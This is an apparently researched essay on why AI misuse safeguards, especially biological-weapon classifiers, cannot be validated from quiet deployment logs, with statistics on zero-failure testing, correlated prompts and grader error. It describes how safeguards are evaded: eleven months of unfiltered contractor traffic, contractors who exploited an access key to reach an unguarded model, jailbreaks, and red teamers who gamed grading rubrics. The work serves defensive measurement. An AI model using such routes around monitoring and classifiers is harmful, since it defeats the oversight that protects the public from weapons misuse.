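# Validating AI safeguards against attacks too rare to observe in deployment

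## Why a quiet deployment says little about a safeguard

AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions on almost any subject from anyone who opens an account. Some of the information they can provide would help a person do serious harm, so the companies use safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, running a classifier (a second model that reads the conversation and blocks dangerous content), monitoring stored conversations, or banning accounts. An attack is a deliberate attempt to get prohibited help despite these safeguards.

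For common kinds of misuse, a developer can judge a safeguard by its record. People often try to write scam messages with AI assistants, and a reviewer who samples the traffic will find some attempts that the safeguard caught and others that it missed. But the attacks that worry developers most, especially attempts to get help with a biological weapon, may be so rare that a year of traffic contains none. The record can then look the same whether the safeguard works or was never switched on.

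### The safeguards and the attacks they are for

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards against this kind of attack that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The main ones are classifiers, themselves language models, that read the assistant's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. Anthropic's staff listed prohibited uses, clearly permitted uses and uses in between, generated synthetic conversations of each kind, and trained the classifiers on those. Slower monitors review the traffic afterwards, and they perform better because they can use more computation on each conversation, but they cannot interrupt one. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks (prompting techniques that get a model to drop its restrictions), hires firms to watch forums and black markets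 for them, and retrains the classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery. Vetted customers can get exemptions from some of the blocking.

The attacker Anthropic has in mind has roughly an undergraduate science degree and wants substantial help making and using a weapon. Biosecurity specialists the company consulted described that work as slow, demanding of skill and prone to failure, and Anthropic concluded that a model would add most of the danger through repeated exchanges over a long time. Its classifiers therefore target universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most prohibited questions in a domain. Anthropic says in the accompanying announcement that the measures do not aim to stop narrower jailbreaks or to withhold single, commonly available facts. An attack of this sort therefore takes many messages, so a count of messages is only a rough substitute for a count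 of attackers.

One stated purpose of the slower monitors is to assess how often something breaches the classifiers. In effect, the company planned to estimate the classifiers' failure rate from its own traffic, which works only if the traffic contains breaches and the monitors detect them.

### One equation, two unknowns

Prevalence, p, is the share of all interactions that are attacks. The miss rate, m, is the probability that an attack gets past the safeguards, and the detection rate is 1 − m. With N interactions in a period,

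expected successful attacks = N × p × m

The developer knows N and wants to know m. Suppose a billion exchanges pass without a known incident. Three situations could explain this.

| Prevalence | Attacks in a billion exchanges | Miss rate | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 100% | 1 |

If attacks arrive independently, the number of successes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−Npm), which is 37% in every row. Because p and m appear only as a product, a quiet period puts an upper limit on the product but not on m alone. If the expected number of successes had been three, the developer would have had only a 5% chance of seeing none, so a product much above three in a billion is hard to believe. But a safeguard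 that stops 99 attacks in 100 is exactly as likely to produce a quiet period as one that stops none and faces a hundredth as many attacks.

Even ten billion quiet exchanges would only lower the limit on the product tenfold, leaving the split between the two factors as uncertain as before. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The two factors affect the data only through their product, so no amount of such data is enough to estimate them separately.

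How strongly a quiet log supports a safeguard depends on how many attacks there were to stop. Compare a safeguard that misses 1% of attacks with one that misses all of them. If the traffic brings ten attacks on average, a log with no successful attacks is about 20,000 times as likely under the working safeguard, which would settle the matter. If the traffic brings 0.1 attacks on average, such a log is only 1.1 times as likely, so it provides almost no evidence that the safeguard works.

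Even this assumes that every successful attack is discovered. Someone who gets useful help with a pathogen does not report it, and any consequences might appear years later with no visible connection to a chat log. If only one success in a hundred becomes known, a period with ten attacks provides no more evidence than a period with an expected 0.1 attacks in which every success is discovered, and the ratio falls back to 1.1.

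Safeguards do catch some attacks, but the number of catches is not enough to determine m. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (CBS News, 2026) covers one set of catches, and *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic's remark that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of this kind. The expected number of catches is N × p × (1 − m), which has the same two unknowns, so five blocked attempts could be five out of five or five out of fifty. Catches and successes together would give m only if the count of successes were complete, and the developer does not have a complete count.

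No one has a good independent figure for p either. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that very few people want to carry out such an attack, that those who do face many barriers, and that people mostly do not act anyway. On that view, the first real attempt is likely to come well after models have made it feasible, and a log could show no attacks long after a safeguard had become necessary. Anthropic's own numbers are judgements. According to thezvi, the company puts the chance that any one well-resourced actor attempts a novel weapon at between 1% and 10%, which does not account for how many such actors exist.

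### Eleven months with the classifiers off

Anthropic disclosed a real instance of this problem in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), a periodic assessment of catastrophic risks from its models. The company's biological classifiers had not been running on part of its traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this traffic came from the human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The classifiers did not run there at all from May 2025, when the first model with the new classifiers was released, until April 2026.

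Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had done the vetting, and many of them had no screening that could have stopped even the lower tier of attacker in Anthropic's threat model. A footnote concedes that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, in a red-teaming role. (A red team consists of people or models engaged to attack a system so that its developers can measure its weaknesses.)

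The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Had the logging stayed on, the slower monitors would have had some chance of noticing content that the classifiers should have stopped. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was published about nine months after the gap opened. It lists the classifiers among the company's protections and rates the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon "very low but not negligible". In August the company revised its February rating to low and admitted that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

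To find out what had gone through, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every human turn from the affected period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning that the same information could serve legitimate research or a weapon. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

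The classifiers' miss rate on these platforms was therefore 100% for eleven months, and nothing in the traffic revealed the fault. There was no known misuse, but that would also have been true if the classifiers had been working.

In one respect the lapse is more informative than ordinary traffic. With the classifiers off, their m was exactly 1, so the absence of misuse bears directly on p. If the search missed nothing, zero attacks in 133 million exchanges put prevalence below about one in 44 million, at 95% confidence. This limit is per message, but people decide whether to attack, and the limit per person is much weaker. Zero attackers among 50,000 people shows only that fewer than about one person in 17,000 is an attacker, which would allow up to about 6,000 attackers on a service with 100 million users.

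Contractors are also an unusual sample. Their employer knows who they are, and they have reason to expect that somebody will read what they write, so they probably behave better than the public. On the other hand, an attacker looking for weak points might seek out this kind of job.

The search could have missed an attacker who gets dangerous help gradually over many exchanges, because each question may look like ordinary biology. Anthropic's point about short conversations is somewhat reassuring, since they leave little room for a long campaign. thezvi doubts that dangerous help has to build up gradually, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or two steps, and a single exchange could then make a large difference.

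The red-teaming transcripts are another weak point. Anthropic thought an attacker could have got in through a red-teaming job, and that attacker's transcripts would have looked like assigned work. Staff read 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Thirty harmless transcripts are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 30 harmful ones among the rest. The transcripts could also be used to check the search, since anyone who knew how many biological red-teaming conversations took place on the platforms could work out what share the search found.

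Anthropic drew the conclusion that matters most for measurement, which is that the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. thezvi agrees, and adds that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had gone around them and not through them. The miss rate has a part for each. If a share u of attacks arrives by routes that the classifier does not cover, and the classifier misses a share c of the attacks that it does see, then

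m = u + (1 − u) × c

With c at 1% and u at 5%, the overall miss rate is about 6%, and a perfect classifier would only lower it to 5%. Anthropic has red-teamed the classifier extensively, and this measures c. The contractor platforms belong to u, as does a second incident there. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it to access models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which ran without blocking biological classifiers for about two weeks of that time. The company learned of the incident from an outside tip.

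### What the flags can and cannot add

A developer who cannot count successes might look to the flags instead. The flag rate, f, is the share of all traffic that a safeguard flags or blocks, and nearly all of that traffic is innocent. The share of flags that are real attacks is

p × (1 − m) / f

Suppose one exchange in 10 million is an attack, and a safeguard detects 99% of attacks and flags 0.05% of all exchanges. Ten million exchanges then produce about 5,000 flags and contain one attack, which the safeguard almost certainly catches. Only about one flag in 5,000 is an attack, even though the safeguard is excellent by ordinary standards, because the base rate of attacks is so low.

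Over a billion exchanges, the same safeguard raises 500,000 flags, 99 of them on attacks. Suppose an update leaves the classifier unable to recognise attacks, but it still flags the same innocent conversations. The total would fall by 99. A total near 500,000 varies by about 700 in either direction by chance, so a chart of flags would not show the loss.

Reading every flag would show which ones were real attacks, but at five minutes each, half a million flags would take about 42,000 hours, or some twenty years of one person's working time. The usual remedy is a second filter, but it can discard real attacks along with false alarms. In Anthropic's monitoring of AI use by its own staff, according to thezvi, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 and in two cases discarded most of the true ones. If a filter of that kind kept half the attacks in the example, reviewers would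 face a manageable 2,700 or so flags, roughly one in 55 of them real. But the detection rate of the whole chain would have fallen from 99% to just under 50%, and reviewers could not detect the drop because they would see only the flags that reached them.

False alarms are also easier to see than missed attacks. A developer can measure the flag rate on any day's traffic, and innocent users complain when a classifier blocks them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a classifier to trigger on many fewer benign biology requests. That improvement shows up in traffic at once, but a loss in detection would not, so Anthropic had to check separately that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful content. A developer who tuned a classifier on live traffic alone would see the false alarms but not the missed attacks, and would tend to loosen the classifier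 step by step.

### Absent, unseen or deterred

A deployment may have no recorded attacks because nobody has attempted one. In that case, the safeguard has not been tested in deployment, and its quality will start to matter when somebody attacks.

Attacks can also go undetected, so harm can accumulate without appearing in the logs. An attacker might spread harmless-looking questions over several accounts, or use a route that isn't logged. If the developer has kept the conversations, later searches with better models can find some of these attacks. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) presents misuse cases that the company found in real use.

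Deterrence is harder to handle, because it makes p depend on the safeguard. Would-be attackers hear that the system blocks such requests and bans the people who make them, and they do not try. Write q for the prevalence that would obtain with no safeguard, and d for the share of attackers whom the safeguard puts off. Then p = q × (1 − d), and

expected successful attacks = N × q × (1 − d) × m

Suppose a safeguard deters 90% of attackers and stops 80% of the rest. It prevents 98% of the attacks that would succeed without it, but a red team would score it at 80% because red teamers are not deterred. The benefit to society may be smaller than 98%, since some deterred attackers will use another company's model instead.

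Deterrence depends on what people believe about a safeguard, even if they are wrong. A contractor in late 2025 who assumed that the classifiers were running had a reason to hold back, although they were off on that platform. A broken safeguard's reputation can therefore keep attacks out of the log until word of the fault gets out, and p then rises when m is at its worst. Anthropic evidently thinks that publicity affects attempts, since it withheld details of the threats it had prioritised from its 2025 account of the safeguards to avoid making attempted misuse more likely. Announcing that the safeguard was off and counting the attacks that followed would cleanly separate deterrence from a simple lack of attackers, but no responsible developer would run that experiment.

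A developer who stages attacks can measure m without knowing p, at least for attacks of that kind. If a run of tests produces no failures, elementary statistics gives an upper limit on m. The tests can come from red teams or from models that generate attacks in bulk. They can also be planted tests, which are harmless imitations of an attack inserted into the live system. A planted test sent through a contractor's account in May 2025 could have exposed the faulty flag within the month. A separate body of evidence addresses whether results on imitations carry over to real attackers. Some failures are too rare to turn up in any practical number of tests. For these, extreme-value statistics extrapolates from the worst cases observed, importance sampling makes rare failures appear more often and then corrects the estimate, and staged simulation splits one very rare event into a chain of less rare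 ones. Fraud investigators have long had to estimate what they failed to catch, and insurers have to price disasters that have produced hardly any claims. Someone still has to combine the measured m with an estimate of p that rests largely on judgement.

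## What a run of tests with no failures can prove

Stopping every staged attack doesn't show that a safeguard's miss rate m is zero. The useful number is the largest m that could plausibly have produced that result.

### The rule of three

Suppose that n attacks are independent and that each has the same probability m of getting past the safeguard. The chance that the safeguard stops all of them is (1 − m)^n. The upper confidence bound at 95% is the value of m that would make this chance 5%:

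m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a safeguard passes n independent tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 tests with no failures, the miss rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such tests, and lowering the bound by another factor of ten takes ten times as many. Importance sampling can reduce the number of tests, but it requires further assumptions.

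The 95% means that if m were above the bound, at least one attack would have got through in at least 95% of such runs. This is not the same as a 95% chance that m is below the bound, which would also depend on what the developer had reason to believe before the test.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to public sets of harmful requests. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 such prompts would pass it without a failure 59% of the time, and a model that does so for 1 in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time. A clean run still puts the harm rate below 0.57%. It is also good evidence for distinguishing between high rates, since it multiplies the odds of a 0.5% harm rate over a 1% rate by about 14. It multiplies the odds of 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3.

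### When 30,000 tests are worth 100

A language model can easily write 30,000 attack prompts, but many of them will be variations on a few ideas. A safeguard that detects an idea will probably stop most of its variations, so testing more of them adds little information.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each attack template produces s prompts, and the outcomes of two prompts from the same template have correlation ρ, then

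design effect = 1 + (s − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of tests divided by the design effect. Suppose 30,000 prompts come from 10 templates, with 3,000 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template. The design effect is about 301, so the effective sample size is about 100. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3%, compared with 0.01% if all 30,000 tests are treated as independent.

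Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the zero-failure formula is only a rough shortcut, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own miss rate drawn from a common distribution. In this example, that model gives a bound of about 0.6%. The shortcut overstated the bound by a factor of five, while the raw count understated it by a factor of nearly sixty.

Both figures are averages over templates, but an attacker looking for a universal jailbreak needs only one template that works. If the 10 templates are a random sample of those that attackers might try, their failure is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 26% of all templates working at least some of the time. That figure depends mainly on the number of templates tested, so testing more prompts per template would not change it much.

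The correlation is also hard to estimate. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models mention individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. This reduced the effective sample from 2,400 answers to 407. Estimating ρ for a safeguard requires both passes and failures, so a run without failures gives no information about how failures cluster. A developer has to take ρ from elsewhere, perhaps from an older safeguard that the same templates sometimes beat.

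Published results often omit the data needed for such a correction. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't include the total number of bad responses, so outside readers can't calculate the rate per response.

When a human red teamer sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial. If a hundred experts each run a campaign and all fail, this shows only that a campaign of that kind succeeds less than about 3% of the time. But one campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose it would break a weak safeguard 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If it fails, the odds that the safeguard is strong rise by a factor of nine. Shifting the odds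 that much towards a harm rate of 0.05% rather than 0.1% would take about 4,400 fixed prompts, none of them causing harm. Those success rates are Kaur's illustrations. A developer could measure the 90% rate by having the same red team attack a system known to be vulnerable, but laboratories almost never report such a figure.

### Loans that never default

Banks have a similar problem with loans to governments and other banks, which can go for years without a default. Assuming a default rate of zero would be reckless. In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, Pluto and Tasche (2005) proposed a method called most prudent estimation. It adds the assumption that the bank has ranked its borrowers correctly, so that a better grade is never riskier than a worse one.

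Their example has 100 borrowers in grade A, the safest, 400 in B and 300 in C, and nobody defaults during the year. Under the ranking, A's default rate can be at most equal to the rates of B and C. If all three rates are equal, all 800 borrowers are evidence about A's rate. For B, the cautious assumption is that it is as risky as C, which pools 700 borrowers. Including A's borrowers would not be cautious, because it would assume that B is as safe as A. C has no riskier grade to pool with, so its estimate uses only its own 300 borrowers.

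| Grade | Borrowers | Pooled sample | 95% bound, independent defaults | 95% bound, correlated defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 800 | 0.37% | 1.31% |
| B | 400 | 700 | 0.43% | 1.45% |
| C | 300 | 300 | 0.99% | 2.78% |

On its own, grade A would have had a bound of about 3%. But pooling also means that defaults in other grades raise A's bound. If two borrowers in B and one in C default, it rises from 0.37% to 0.97%, even though nobody in A has defaulted.

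The last column accounts for borrowers sharing an economy. In this model, each borrower's financial condition combines a common factor with a private one, and the borrower defaults if the total falls below a threshold. The chance of a year without defaults is an average over good and bad states of the common factor. Pluto and Tasche set the correlation at 12%, the lowest value for corporate loans in the Basel II rules on bank capital. The bounds roughly triple, because a good economy could explain a year without defaults. Five such years in a row are harder to attribute to luck, and they lower the bound for A to 0.16%.

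A developer could rank attacks in the same way, with plain requests at the bottom, known jailbreaks above them and new attacks by experts at the top. Expert tests with no failures would then also count as evidence about plain requests. But no number of tests with lower-ranked attacks would lower the bound for expert attacks, which are the riskiest. The ranking may also be wrong, since a crude trick sometimes works where a sophisticated one fails.

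Pluto and Tasche left open which confidence level a bank should use, and the choice matters: the independent bound for A runs from 0.09% at 50% confidence to 0.86% at 99.9%. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, removed this choice. If every default rate is equally plausible at the start, then after k defaults among n borrowers the average of the updated beliefs is

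(k + 1) / (n + 2)

A slightly more cautious prior estimates the failure rate as (k + 1) / (n + 1) after k failures in n tests. Under this prior, there is exactly a 95% chance that the true rate is below the classical 95% bound, which is how people tend to interpret that bound. After 30,000 clean tests, either formula gives about 1 in 30,000, a third of the 95% bound.

The assumption about correlation can matter far more than the choice of confidence level. With one default among 1,000 borrowers, Tasche's estimate of the default probability is 0.2% if defaults are independent and 2.7% if the correlation is 0.24, the top of the Basel range. He sees no convincing reason to prefer one value in that range to another.

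### Requirements beyond the reach of testing

Engineers encountered the limits of failure-free testing long before AI developers did. Rules for civil aircraft require critical systems to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is reasonable, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that if the probability of failure were one in a billion per ten-hour flight, a single test copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and ten thousand copies running at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one.

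Finding and fixing faults does not avoid this problem. After 40 failures in one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures that the system had reached. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the rest take longer to find because they rarely cause failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program has to come largely from a new period without failures. This is a problem for AI safeguards because developers retrain them often, and each retraining weakens the earlier test results as evidence.

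In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives 275 million miles without a death. By 2020, the self-driving company Waymo had driven just over 20 million miles, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020).

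Butler and Finelli noted that very high reliability can be tested in a system that is seldom called on and quick to test. A safeguard against rare attacks is such a system. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, their million years of testing shrinks to about 16 months. If the safeguard faces ten attacks a year, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would let through an average of one attack a century, and 3,000 independent tests without a failure would be enough to support that rate. But attackers can retry, and if their attempts are independent, someone who makes a thousand against this safeguard has a 63% chance of getting through.

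### Counting what was known before the tests

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate ultra-high reliability in complex software, even by combining tests with other evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference is a later attempt to make that combination rigorous and draw stronger conclusions from a feasible number of tests. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify that much detail, and when the data contain no failures, the unjustified parts of the prior can determine the result. The conservative version needs only two main inputs, a reliability goal and the assessor's confidence, θ, that the system already meets it. Many priors fit those inputs, and the method uses the one that makes the final claim hardest to support.

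With no failures in testing, the worst case is easy to describe. If the system meets the goal, it only just does so. If it does not, its failure rate is just above the rate that the assessor wants to claim, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After n clean tests, the odds in favour of the claim are then about

θ / (1 − θ) × e^(n × (claimed rate − goal))

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the RAND problem, with the goal that the car be 100 times safer than human drivers. They calculated how many miles without a death an assessor needs to claim with 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the car meets this goal starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs 69 million miles. One who is only 10% confident starts at odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million, well above the 275 million that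 the classical method requires.

The same formula works for a safeguard. Suppose the goal is a miss rate of at most 1 in a million, and the claim to be supported is a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the safeguard meets the goal needs about 7,500 clean tests, compared with 30,000 under the classical method. With only 10% confidence, the assessor needs about 52,000. No amount of testing can support a claim of a miss rate lower than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

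The result then depends on what justifies the 90% confidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest using simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means, simulated driving, and the share of similar systems, verified in the same way, that had no safety faults in long use. Insurers likewise price new risks partly from experience with older ones. AI safeguards have little comparable evidence. Nobody can verify a language model the way engineers verify a simple backup circuit, and the short history of AI safeguards includes Anthropic's eleven-month lapse on its contractor platforms. An assessor who had been 90% confident of a one-in-a-million miss rate there would have been badly wrong.

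The method also requires much more testing than the classical analysis once failures occur. To support a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, it requires about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion in the classical analysis. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to dependent tests, but the assessor must also state how confident they are that the outcomes are positively or negatively dependent.

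Updates need similar care. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that has driven 69 million miles without a failure and whose maker then changes the software. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, another 19 million miles are enough. At 80%, the figure is 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the strong prior belief was about the old version and supports the new one only as far as the assessor trusts the comparison. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes giving old evidence less weight when operating conditions change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which limits a vehicle's early deployment and expands it as safe operation increases confidence. This suits cars because every mile tests the car, but a month of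 chat traffic with no failures may have included no attacks to test the safeguard.

### When the grader is wrong

All these calculations assume that each attack is correctly graded as a success or a failure. When there are tens of thousands of outputs to check, the grader is usually a language model, and it makes mistakes.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and the grader wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 safe outputs as harmful. A million tests would then produce about 10 real failures and 1,000 false positives, so the raw count would overstate the failure rate about a hundredfold. A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is also a generous assumption. *AICompanionBench* (2026) measured how often 20 AI graders found harm in harmless conversations with AI companions, and the rates ranged from 3% to 90%. Even the lowest is 30 times the rate assumed here, though judging companionship may be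 harder than recognising instructions for a weapon.

The standard correction comes from work that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed it for AI graders. It uses the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of safe outputs that it passes. The flagged share of all outputs consists of real failures that the grader catches and safe outputs that it wrongly flags, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out in its derivation:

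flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Correcting the flagged share for the grader's errors works well when failures are common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% to decide whether pairs of review comments made the same criticism. With those values, a flagged share of 20% stays at 20% after correction, and one of 5% falls to 2.1%. But a flagged share of 3% would produce a negative rate, because it is lower than the grader's false-positive rate of 3.2%.

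Rare failures are always in that region. In the example with a million tests, chance moves the number of false positives by about 32 in either direction, which is three times the number of real failures. The specificity would also have to be known very precisely. People would have to label about 10 million safe outputs to estimate a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 1 in 100,000, and even that error is as large as the failure rate. In practice, there are few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one catalogue of films, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

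*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that accounts for this uncertainty. It adjusts the pass mark for the grader's errors, then makes it stricter because the error rates are estimated from a limited human-labelled sample. As a result, an unsafe model seldom passes, but testing for rare failures requires many human labels. Suppose the target failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the grader has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and a sensitivity of 90%. By the paper's formula, even a perfect system would need about 330,000 human-labelled safe outputs to have a 50% chance of passing. It would take less labelling for people to read the 30,000 test outputs themselves.

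*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that calibrating a grader once and reusing the result can fail. The correction for grader error divides by a measure of the grader's quality, so a mismatch in calibration causes a larger error when that measure is small. On biology questions, the same grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using a shared calibration ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence. A developer who retrains a safeguard may therefore need to recalibrate the grader too, because the outputs that get through will have changed.

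For rare failures, it is usually better to have people read everything the grader flags. In the example, they would read about 1,000 outputs in a million, which removes the false positives without any correction. But it doesn't find the failures that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader of AI agents that handle customer transactions, which caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. In one batch, the grader flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When nothing is flagged, the Rogan-Gladen formula estimates a failure rate of zero or less, whatever the grader's sensitivity.

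The zero-failure bound can allow for missed failures. If people confirm none of the flags, the upper bound becomes

m ≈ 3 / (n × sensitivity)

With a sensitivity of 20%, 30,000 independent tests would show only that the miss rate is below 1 in 2,000. Measuring the sensitivity requires outputs known to be harmful. A working safeguard lets almost none through, so the developer has to produce them another way, such as by running the same attacks on a model with its safeguards removed.

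## Building synthetic attacks and measuring what gets past

A safeguard's miss rate depends on the attacks used to measure it. Deployment provides almost no examples, so developers have to create their own. They must decide who the attacker is, which requests to include, who or what writes the attacks, and how to recognise a successful one. Any of these decisions can change the measured rate by more than sampling error does.

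### Making the sample

The starting point is a threat model, which describes the attacker the safeguard has to stop. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three parts: the criteria for a successful attack, a probability distribution over attackers' goals, and the conditions attackers work under, such as their knowledge and resources. Anthropic's threat model for biology largely settles the criteria. Its attacker needs help over many exchanges, so the event to measure is a universal jailbreak.

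The developer then needs a set of prohibited requests, and public sets are often poor. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one with 160 prompts. Ordinary models had given supposedly harmful answers to these prompts 31% to 52% of the time without any jailbreak, but many of the prompts were innocent. Only one of the ten meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did so.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble with an established set of misuse questions, because two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of them without refusing. They then had a model rewrite the questions to be more dangerous. They kept a question if several capable models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained model refused it, and weaker models that anyone can download usually got it wrong. The last condition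 matters because an attacker who can get the answer from a freely available model doesn't need to get past a safeguard. This filtering left 50 biology questions out of 4,800 candidates.

People can write the attacks on these requests, usually for a bounty. Models can also write them in bulk, or a program can vary known jailbreaks by translating, rewording and combining them. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a largely automatic process, which they used to train and test a monitor against hacking. They started from public catalogues of hacking techniques, to cover the field, and created objectives and descriptions of the computer systems involved. A language model playing the attacker talked to the target model and changed its approach when it met a refusal. This produced about 21,500 conversations, which a model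 divided into parts and labelled harmful or harmless. They excluded parts that the labelling model was unsure about from both training and testing, which probably makes the test easier than real traffic.

Developers also train safeguards on synthetic attacks, so a fair test needs kinds of attack that the safeguard has not seen. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper that introduced Anthropic's classifiers, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with methods absent from the training data. The model blocked 14% of such attempts on its own and over 95% with the classifiers.

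### Grading against an unguarded model

To grade an answer, Anthropic's researchers put the same question to a helpful-only model, which was trained to be useful but not trained to refuse. One language model lists the key points of the helpful-only model's answers in a rubric, and another scores the attack's answer by the points it matches. The attack succeeds on that question if it earns at least half of the helpful-only model's score.

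A jailbreak often makes the answer it obtains worse, so the comparison is needed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied two attacks of a kind that had evaded earlier classifiers to a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Attackers can also game the rubrics. Sharma and colleagues found that their most successful red teamers had mostly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that collected points by volume. A count of graded successes can therefore overstate how much useful help got past the safeguards.

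Testing an unguarded model also gives the right denominator for the miss rate, which is the number of attacks that could have worked. Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of their red teamers' queries on several versions of the system. The helpful-only model, which had no safeguards, gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, the ordinary safety-trained model to 14%, and the model with both classifiers to 0.5%. Since 84% of the queries failed even without safeguards, the miss rate among attacks that could have worked is about 3%, six times the 0.5% measured across all queries.

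Switching safeguards off one at a time shows which of them block harmful requests. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's model with its full safeguards, with the biological classifiers off, and with every biological safeguard removed. Every version with full safeguards refused all of the requests in one set. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused them, so the model's own training was contributing almost nothing to those refusals. Testing only the complete system would have missed this. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in the set.

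### What the reported number counts

Published red-team results use several statistics that are easy to confuse.

| Statistic | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Success per prompt | How often does a single attempt of this kind get a harmful answer? |
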